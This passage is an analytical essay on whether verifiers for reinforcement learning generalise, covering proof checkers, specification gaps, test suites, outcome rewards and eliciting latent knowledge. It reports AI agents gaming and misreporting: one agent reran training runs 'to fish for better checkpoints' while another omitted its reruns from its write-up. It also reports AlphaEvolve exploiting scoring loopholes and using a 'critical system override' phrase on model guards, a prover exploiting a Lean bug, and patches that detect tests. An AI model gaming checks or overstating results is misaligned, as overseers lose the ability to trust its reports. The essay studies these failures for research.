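Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. Even experts at first misjudged AlphaGo's move 37. But people can recognise some correct outputs they could never have produced, such as the factors of RSA-896. The premise that people cannot supply the reward therefore holds only for outputs that they can neither judge unaided nor check with the help available.

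Exact checkers have already taken AI beyond what humans have achieved in parts of mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives the example of OpenAI solving one of the famously hard Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but it can't assess whether the theorem is worth caring about.

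Speakers in Patel's September debate saw the same division in AI research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects that deciding what they want will be the last thing left to people, even if AI does all the technical work. O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable target from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal beforehand. His example was the decision to train a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. He regards that decision as a leap of human intuition, and no existing metric would have shown it to be the better choice.

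Exact checkers clearly don't cover everything, then, although the range of tasks they do cover can grow.

### Letting the policy generalise instead

If a model trained only on checkable tasks also got better at uncheckable ones, its developers wouldn't need a reward for the uncheckable tasks. Only the policy would have to generalise. This possibility is the most direct challenge to the premise that the reward must come from a verifier that generalises.

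A discussion on LessWrong asked whether there is a "generalisation barrier" between tasks that are easy to verify and those that are hard to verify. Jacob Pfau separated this from the broader question of how well reinforcement learning generalises from any task to any other. He considered neighbouring tasks, such as training on olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. He guessed that a model would most likely need 3 to 10 times as many training examples from the checkable task as it would from the target task.

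A factor of ten would make training more expensive but still feasible, since a program that can score five million answers for R1-Zero can also score fifty million. But Pfau's figure is a guess, and he warns that diminishing returns mean there isn't really a constant factor. His two tasks are also similar. Nobody knows how many olympiad problems it would take to improve a model's judgement of a research plan, or whether any number would be enough.

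In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel offers history as evidence for wide transfer. Researchers first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and such models are now useful in many other areas. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the models' skill carried over to those areas or developers applied the same training method there with new rewards. DeepSeek, for example, also used preference-based rewards to train R1 for general conversation.

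Some evidence points against transfer. In *Tulu 3*, models trained on school word problems with a weaker KL penalty usually did worse on broader tests. Schulman said in the September debate that reinforcement learning narrows models' range in creative writing, so that they return to the same themes and even the same character names. Neither observation rules out transfer, since a model could get better at reasoning while its fiction becomes less varied.

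A proper experiment would train one copy of a model on checkable tasks and another on the target task, then compare them on the target task. This comparison requires trustworthy judgments, so researchers can run it only on target tasks that people or programs can check. They can simulate an uncheckable task by leaving a checkable task's rewards out of training, but they would have to assume that the pattern holds for tasks that humans really can't check.

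Even if transfer produced a policy that writes excellent research plans, developers might not be able to tell that the plans were excellent without trying them out.

### Limits that may come first

Verifier generalisation is not *the* bottleneck if something else stops progress first. One candidate is the small amount of information in the reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model in pre-training can learn from every token (a word or part of one), while reinforcement learning on machine-checkable tasks may take thousands or even millions of tokens to yield a single bit of information.

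One bit is the most that a yes-or-no verdict can carry. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of the answers, the average information in a verdict is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A verifier's accept-or-reject verdict gives about 0.95 bits of information per attempt when it accepts three answers in eight, but about 0.01 bits when it accepts one in a thousand. The hardest problems therefore give the least information per attempt, even with a perfect verifier.

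Millidge drew a different lesson from the single bit, which is that a verdict on the final answer contains only what matters. A model that learns by imitation has to match every token of an example, including many irrelevant ones that obscure the useful part. O'Neill added that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters very little. This helps to preserve general abilities but also limits how much new knowledge the training can add. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that reinforcement learning is better at improving an already capable model than at making a weak one capable.

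Mao and colleagues found direct evidence that the starting model matters. Two versions of OLMo-2 each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. Both versions had the same accurate verifier, so the verifier doesn't explain the gap.

The supply of tasks may also limit progress. Yang and colleagues argue that continued progress requires varied, solvable and relevant tasks as well as reliable feedback. As a model improves, a fixed set of problems reveals fewer of its weaknesses.

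Patel argued in June 2026 that a task must also be repeatable many times. A model can attempt a competition problem thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point, but a company can't do that with a product launch, even though sales would eventually give a fairly clear score. An accurate verifier is of little use for training if the policy gets only a handful of attempts.

Sutton now emphasises continual learning instead. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Most language models stop learning when training ends. An agent that kept learning would still need verification to distinguish good updates from bad ones, but a verifier alone wouldn't provide continual learning.

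### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research suits this kind of progress even better than mathematics does. AI companies mainly want training recipes that work, while mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures may not give them much of it.

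If Patel is right, developers might not need a verifier that extrapolates to every field. AI could do the checkable work of improving AI, and the resulting systems might learn to do uncheckable work some other way, perhaps from far fewer attempts.

Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a score that captures the real goal and resists gaming. Somebody has to do this before a system can improve the score, and Wu thinks it is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. He argues that a real advance should show up on many such measures at once.

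Using several measures makes gaming harder, since a trick that raises one may not raise the rest. But the reply doesn't fully answer Wu, because Patel's measures are useful for ranking finished models, while Wu is concerned with what happens when a system is strongly optimised to raise them.

AI research appears to be speeding up regardless. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. According to this summary, capabilities there are advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. According to Patel's account of the same report, the doubling applies to well-scoped tasks, where a shortage of good verifiers would hurt least. The finding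 is therefore some evidence against the bottleneck argument for the near future, but hardly any evidence against it where work is hard to judge.

### A research task with a measurable goal

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that bears on this dispute. Epoch asked two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

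Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Epoch put the figure at 15% after excluding improvements that broke the terms of the task and adjusting for Sol's method making training much slower. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

Both agents overstated their success. They reran nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that they understood this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. Human researchers had to examine the work to find out what had happened.

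Two newer models, which probably had SDPO in their training data, also didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the method without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

The goal was measurable, so the lack of a score can't explain the failure. That counts against the simple view that AI will soon do whatever people can measure. But Epoch tested finished models and didn't train any on this task, so its results don't show how far such training would get. That training would also be hard to run. If each attempt took 3,000 processor-hours, five million attempts (roughly the number of answers in R1-Zero's training) would take 15 billion processor-hours. Patel's June point about repetition applies fully here.

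The reruns also show that a verifier can be unreliable even when the goal is measurable. Each score was a real measurement, but the best of many noisy scores overstates how good a method is. An agent trained on such scores might learn to rerun its methods more often instead of improving them.

In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, agents had to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics processor. Fable 5 set a new record, and it also gamed the specification. It may have done so much better than on Epoch's larger task because an agent can try many ideas cheaply on a task like this. But the tasks also differ in how much invention they require, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cost per attempt. One human paper and a handful of agents are also a narrow basis for any general conclusion.

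### Which premises hold

The evidence supports the premise that reinforcement learning can teach only what the reward distinguishes, if "teach" excludes bringing out abilities the model already has. Exact checkers also clearly don't cover some valuable work, such as choosing which questions to ask. How much they miss will depend on how much work can be checked with rules, proofs and measured outcomes.

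The premise that people can't supply the reward is less secure, because it depends on how much help they have. Machine critics may let people judge outputs that they couldn't judge alone.

It is still an open question whether the reward must come from a verifier that generalises beyond what humans can check. Skills learned on checkable tasks may transfer to other tasks, but nobody has shown how far. If they don't transfer far enough, progress depends on whether learned verifiers stay accurate on harder problems, stronger policies and new subjects, especially once a policy is training against them.

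The claim that no other constraint limits training sooner is false in general. The weaker OLMo-2 version barely improved despite having an accurate verifier, and Epoch's task is too expensive to repeat at the scale of current training. Verifier generalisation is still likely to be the bottleneck where attempts can be repeated at that scale, the policy sometimes succeeds, and neither people nor exact checkers can tell when it has.

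## Rewards that do not rest on human judgment: rules, formal proofs and real-world outcomes

On the tasks that exact checkers cover, developers don't need a learned verifier that generalises. But a program can apply fixed rules perfectly and still reward the wrong thing if the rules leave out part of what the designers wanted.

### Why novelty makes no difference to an exact checker

A learned verifier infers from examples what good outputs look like, so it may misjudge an output unlike any of them. An exact checker instead applies the rules that define success. For example, a chess program can identify checkmate by checking that the king is under attack and that no legal move ends the attack. This works just as well for a position that has never come up in any game.

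AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its neural network took a position as input and gave a probability for each move, along with an estimate $v$, between −1 and 1, of the game's result. A search used these outputs to choose the moves. At the end of each game, the rules determined the result $z$, which was 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and reduced the squared error $(z - v)^2$ for positions in the game.

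Suppose an odd move leads to a position that the network rates at −0.6 for the player who made it, and that player wins. The squared error is $(1 - (-0.6))^2 = 2.56$, so training raises the estimate. One game is weak evidence about one move, since players also win despite mistakes, but over millions of games good moves lead to wins more often. The estimate $v$ is learned and can be wrong about unfamiliar positions. It stayed useful because finished games kept correcting it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that self-play with a perfect verifier is enough for superhuman skill, without human games.

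Formal mathematics offers a similar reward. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a program called the *kernel* checks each proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that any proof passing this check is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody has to read the proof.

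DeepMind built AlphaProof around Lean from the outset, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematical discovery and AI. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean, and it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of those translations were presumably wrong. Such errors do little harm in training, because Lean's kernel still accepts only valid proofs of the mistranslated problem, but they matter much more when somebody wants the answer to the original question.

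An exact checker is also useful only if the policy can produce outputs in the form it accepts. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe a chain of AI systems working on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second system wrote a proof about its size, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof to formalise, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand, even though Lean's kernel could have checked a formal version.

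AI systems have since become much better at writing them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Anthropic's Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about fourteen million lines of Lean. Mathematicians already had a proof of that theorem, but in autumn 2026 AI also produced machine-checked proofs of results that nobody had proved before. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Roughly, the theorem means that no method can compute a matrix's permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially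 with the size of the matrix. (The determinant, which has a very similar formula, is easy to compute.)

A kernel is a program and could have a bug, so mathematicians sometimes run a proof through several. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites verification files showing that six kernels accepted the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof used only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

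### The specification gap

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a rule formally checks and what people meant it to check. For example, a proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question somebody asked.

Two results described as Navier–Stokes blowup can be different theorems. OpenAI's September theorem allows an outside force to act on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force. A reader has to look at the formal statements to see which theorem a given proof establishes. The accompanying prose can also differ from the code. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites the paper *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, which argues that checking an AI's formalisation in Lean doesn't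 guarantee a correct proof in ordinary language.

Formal statements are wrong often enough to affect the standard tests of AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their later versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but this is not a count of faulty problems, because the versions overlap, one problem can trigger several checks, and many findings are only warnings. In one set, ProverBench, a language model's review of the warnings cut the findings from 427 to 277.

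The checks produced a machine-checkable certificate for 398 of the findings. About half of these findings were axioms in ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can "solve" a problem by citing the axiom that states it. Writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof can create the same loophole, because Lean then lets later code use the unproved statement.

Other faults come from Lean's conventions. Division by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers, so a formula can change its meaning without any error message. In one combinatorics problem, the formal version assumed that no number smaller than $N$ was a period of a certain sequence, but the definition made it trivial to prove that a smaller number was a period. Because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, a policy could have proved the theorem and earned a full reward without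 doing any combinatorics.

An AI prover can also expose such a fault by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but proved a weaker statement than the one Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistake in the statement until the proof turned out to be trivial.

Faulty statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as stated. Two provers had solved none of the originals; on the corrected versions, one solved three and the other solved two. In training, the policy wastes attempts on impossible problems and is rewarded on weakened ones for doing less than its designers wanted.

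A proof can also bypass the kernel. Older versions of Lean had a bug that let a search command report success even though no proof had passed the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this failure in at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning. They expect provers trained this way to find any loophole that increases the reward.

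### Who checks the statement

Programs can find only a small share of unfaithful statements. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested automatic probes that look for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and assumptions that a theorem doesn't need. In 45 of the 47 cases where the probes found a counterexample or a contradiction, the statement was faulty. But the probes caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but didn't match the original meaning, so only a comparison with the original wording could reveal the fault.

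Language models can make that comparison, but they raise many false alarms. On a set of 92 problems chosen because they contained known errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screen before human review.

Software has the same problem, and there the statement to prove is usually longer. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix real programming issues and prove that their code meets a formal specification. In its audit, 28.0% of the specifications failed only because they didn't faithfully express the issue. In one setting, the model writes the specification, the code and the proof, and the pass criterion doesn't require the specification to be useful. A policy trained with that criterion as its reward could learn to write specifications that require very little and prove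 that its code meets them.

Even so, formal proof greatly reduces what people have to check. A reviewer of the Fermat proof needs to check that a one-line statement about $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and Lean's basic definitions mean what they should, and can ignore the fourteen million lines. This advantage is largest for questions that people can already state exactly.

It is smaller when the definitions themselves are in doubt. *Calabi-Yau at 50* jokes that anyone who asks for a definition of a quantum field theory in Lean's physics library will get only a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof or definition. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. People still had to decide whether the formal object matched the theory physicists mean.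 A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee also objected that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, which proof checkers do not test for. The proof settles only half of the corresponding Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

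### A scoring function with a hole in it

Many useful exact checks compute a score instead of testing a proof. AlphaEvolve uses such scores to choose which programs a language model should alter next. This searches over programs without training the language model, but it puts similar pressure on the verifier. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that once the checker is correct, the proposals can come from any source, including fixed patterns and random changes.

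Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that getting the checker right was a large part of the work. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Their first problem was a clear case. It concerns how large this ratio can be for a function $f$:

$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

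To compute the numerator of the ratio, one shifts a copy of the function by a distance $t$, multiplies it by the original, and integrates the product. The numerator is the smallest of these integrals over all $t$ from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had already shown that the largest possible ratio is between 0.37 and 0.411, so a function with a ratio above 0.37 would have improved the lower bound.

AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score. For example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 100 points between 0 and 1. A function with height 1 in a tiny sliver around each of those points, and height 0 everywhere else, has almost no area, but the program would estimate its area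 as 1.

In this case the known upper limit of 0.411 revealed the cheating. Without it, a score that was only slightly too high might have passed for a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. A computer can calculate the integrals of such functions directly, so AlphaEvolve could not exploit gaps between sample points. On a related problem, this restriction helped AlphaEvolve improve a bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

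A similar loophole appeared when an exact scoring program relied on answers from language models. In a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve's programs earned money by questioning three guards, played by cheap language models, about which door hid the largest prize. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average out of a possible $110 because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. Later programs earned the full $110 by telling the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth.

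Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, found a subtler leak. He wanted a formula that measures how complicated a geometric singularity is and whose value falls as a standard procedure, called a blow-up (unrelated to blow-up in fluids), simplifies it. Some early candidates used the number of certain objects the procedure had created so far. That number tracks the procedure's progress, so a formula can keep falling just by counting steps, without measuring complexity. Bérczi removed such information from the input and required identical inputs to give identical outputs. He spent more time on the tests and scoring than on any other part of the project.

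### Answer matchers and test suites

The rule-based verifiers used in most reinforcement learning are much cruder than a proof kernel. An answer matcher also applies fixed rules, but they only approximate whether two answers are equal, so it can fail on an unfamiliar output just as a learned verifier can.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured this without human marking. She rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran four widely used checkers on them, counting only forms that each checker claims to handle. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers, depending on the checker. Two of the four were different settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on half of the pairs. For one setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a full stop after a correct answer could get it rejected.

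These rates don't translate directly into lost rewards, because models don't use all the forms equally often. A policy can also learn to leave out the full stop. A more worrying error was a false positive in one checker, which accepts a number $a$ in place of the reference answer $b$ if

$$\frac{|a - b|}{|b|} \le 0.0001$$

The checker rejects 501 when the reference answer is 500, but accepts 10,001 when it is 10,000. Xin found that it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was at least 10,000, and none when it was smaller. The checker accepted 16% of off-by-one answers across all sizes, but this average doesn't show the sharp cut-off. On a counting problem with a large answer, the checker would therefore reward a policy as much for a good estimate as for an exact count.

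Test suites for software more often make the opposite error, accepting code that is wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) sampled 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, and asked a language model to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the issue. According to the November 2026 version of the audit, the tests accept a patch known to be incorrect on 22.4% of the tasks. On three tasks, the only "wrong" patches that passed turned out to be the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi report a higher figure, 28.5%, which they took from an earlier version of the audit.

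Some of the remaining patches are blatant. One skips the fix only when it detects that one of two test functions is running. With a stronger model as the attacker, the share of vulnerable tasks rose to 57.8%. This share depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and a policy that trains against the same tests for thousands of steps may find still more vulnerabilities.

These figures may not reflect the share of wrong solutions in training. Rajan counts a patch as an exploit if it behaves differently from the reference fix on any input tried, and some differences are harmless. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The tasks also come from only two software projects. Rajan separately examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the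 reference on a case that the issue describes, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes.

Tests added as a remedy can reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write new tests, 61.9% of them rejected the correct patch. Tests written by people can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions.

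A checker that makes no mistakes can still test too little. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model should infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only how the answer labels each example. Models trained with reinforcement learning often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Checks that can refute but not confirm

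A *one-sided check* can show that an output is wrong but can't show that it is right. For example, a failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program that passes may still fail on another input. In mathematics, Bérczi based a conjecture on one of his formulas after it had no violations on 71 test singularities. He then found a counterexample, added harder cases to bring the test set to 100, and had to search for a new formula.

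The value of a passed check depends on how easily a wrong output could also pass. A program that gives the wrong result on 1% of inputs has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of passing 100 random tests. A program that fails on only one input in a million will almost certainly pass, and training will favour such programs over ones that fail more often.

For some problems, a one-sided check can be nearly as reliable as a proof. Suppose a policy outputs $C$ as the product of two large matrices $A$ and $B$. The verifier picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. Any difference proves that $C$ is wrong, and a wrong $C$ produces a difference at least half the time, so it passes 20 rounds with a probability below one in a million. This bound holds for every wrong $C$, provided that the verifier picks its random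 lists after the policy has given its answer, so training against the check can't push the pass rate of wrong answers above it. Ordinary test suites have no such guarantee, since a program can fail on exactly the inputs that the tests miss.

One-sided checks, which can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, also exist for some work that no exact checker covers. An engine that creates energy from nothing can't work, and a forecaster who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes a 70% chance each must be wrong about at least one. Passing these checks is only weak evidence of a good design or forecast. Under GRPO, however, an answer that passes gets a positive advantage whenever others in its group fail, just as if the verifier had confirmed it.

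A developer could instead train the policy only on failures, making refuted answers less likely and giving no reward to the rest. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 20% of the time and three wrong answers 40%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a check can refute only the two most common wrong answers. If training eliminates those two and the remaining answers keep their relative odds, the probability of the right answer rises to 67%, even though the check never confirmed that it was right.

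But the result depends on the policy's starting probabilities. If the right answer had started at 1% and the wrong answer that passes the check at 29%, the same procedure would leave the policy wrong about 97% of the time. Withholding rewards from answers that pass doesn't prevent this, because their probability still rises as the refuted answers become less likely. Learning from failures works best when the policy already favours the right answer over the wrong ones that the check can't refute.

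### Outcomes in the world

A developer can also use measured outcomes as the reward, as Silver and Sutton proposed. For example, the reward could depend on whether a forecast comes true, whether a new material has the predicted strength, or whether a rewritten program runs faster.

For forecasts, the reward has to make honest probabilities the best strategy. One way is to give $1 - (p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $q$, the average reward is

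$$1 - (p - q)^2 - q(1 - q)$$

which is highest when $p = q$. A policy therefore can't gain on average by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* proposes applying such rules to the claims that a model makes as it reasons.

The last term of the formula is noise that no forecaster can avoid, and it can easily hide a difference in skill. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one answer is 70% while another is 60%. The better answer scores 0.07 more if the event happens and 0.13 less if it doesn't. Its average lead is only 0.01, and it would take about 340 similar questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome, and if that outcome is the unlikely one, training pushes the whole group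 towards the worse forecast.

Real-world outcomes can also arrive too late to serve as rewards, because a training run can't wait a year after each step. Developers can instead use past events that the model's training data doesn't cover, but they then have to keep the answers from leaking in, for example through a web search. Past events also can't be used to score a plan that nobody has carried out.

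Laboratories can give faster answers, but they cost more. If each measurement cost ten dollars, scoring as many outputs as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero would cost more than $50 million, and many experiments cost far more than ten dollars. Training also relies on a measurement of the outcome, which can be wrong. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* describes reality as the one reward function that a model can't game and can only predict, which may be true of the outcome itself but not of the measurement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) gives the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how it had identified what it made. A policy trained on those reports could have learned to make samples that the analysis misidentified as successes.

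Few AI research systems have even this kind of check. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing, and classed nine as running a closed loop in which results guide the next step. Only one of the nine had external validation inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

Even when an outcome is measured accurately, the reward can reflect something other than the AI system's actions. Suppose a system recommends treatments and earns a reward when patients recover. If doctors start sending it milder cases, its reward rises even though its advice hasn't improved. If the system can influence which cases it gets, it may learn to attract mild ones. Assigning patients at random would remove this confounding, but it requires many patients and isn't always ethical. Measuring a program's speed avoids most of these problems, because a developer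 can run two versions on the same machine within seconds.

Where outcomes are slow or expensive, developers can measure a sample and train a reward model to predict the rest. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* reports a GRPO experiment of this kind, in which the real outcome was the result of running code. When the reward model stayed fixed, its scores rose during training while the real reward, from running the code, fell by 90%. In a second run, the researchers kept refitting the same reward model on real results for 10% of the outputs. The real reward ended six times as high as in the first run, and higher than when a language-model judge supplied the same number of new labels.

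This is good evidence that measured outcomes can limit a reward model's errors, though perhaps not eliminate them. If both runs started from the same level and the 90% fall is relative to that level, the refitted run still lost about 40% of its real reward. The experiment's outcomes were also easy to measure, since running code is quick, cheap and repeatable. Outcomes for a drug or a research plan could take years to arrive, and until then the reward model would have to judge unfamiliar outputs without correction.

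## Whether a verifier trained on human labels learns truth or human approval

A reward model trained on human labels could learn what makes an output correct or what makes people accept it. The difference matters little when people judge accurately, but a great deal when they can't check the output.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Let $T(x)$ be 1 if an output $x$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let $H(x)$ be 1 if a person with the usual time and help would judge $x$ correct, and 0 otherwise. For human-checkable outputs, $T(x) = H(x)$. Suppose a developer collects $n$ labels, all for outputs of this kind, and trains a verifier $V$ to reduce its average error:

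$$\text{error}(V) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V(x_i) - H(x_i)\big|$$

The error is zero whether the verifier has learned $H$ or $T$. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two rules, and neither can a test on held-out examples, because the rules agree on those as well.

| Output | Correct ($T$) | A person would approve ($H$) | Labelled for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 24 = 408" | 1 | 1 | Yes |
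| "17 × 24 = 418" | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A ten-line program that crashes at once | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A 300-page proof with one subtle gap | 0 | 1 | No |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | 1 | 0 | No |

A verifier that has learned $H$ makes no mistakes on the first three rows, but it accepts the faulty proof and rejects the good move. Accepting the faulty proof is exploitable because a policy can learn to write proofs whose gaps people overlook.

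Systematic mistakes in the labels can make $H$ fit them better than $T$ does. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 labels contain an error that people make regularly, such as trusting a confident tone. A verifier that has learned $T$ disagrees with those 200 labels, while one that has learned $H$ predicts all of them. Random errors don't favour $H$, because no rule can predict them. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a pre-trained model may not reproduce some of the errors in its feedback, but will tend to learn a systematic one if a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, accounts for many of the labels.

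Rules other than truth and human approval could also fit the labels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both did well on examples like those in their training.

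### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as a problem of *inaccessible information*. Roughly, a fact is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also reports it. Developers can test a model's prediction of what Alice will say by waiting for her to speak. The model may represent her thoughts to make that prediction, but nobody can check a report of those thoughts the same way. If developers reward the model for plausible reports, it may learn to predict which answer will satisfy the person training it.

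*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this into a precise research problem with the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and other devices. Part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the security camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for plans whose predicted videos the second model rates highly.

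Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video without representing the trick somewhere in its calculations. ARC proposes training a *reporter*, an extra component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

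People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of those cases right:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms, so it reports the theft.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

The human simulator has learned $H$, while the direct translator has learned $T$ only where the predictor's information is correct, since it can't report a theft that the predictor missed. A direct translator would still help a verifier a lot, because a policy could no longer earn a reward just by fooling the camera.

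### Remedies and their counterexamples

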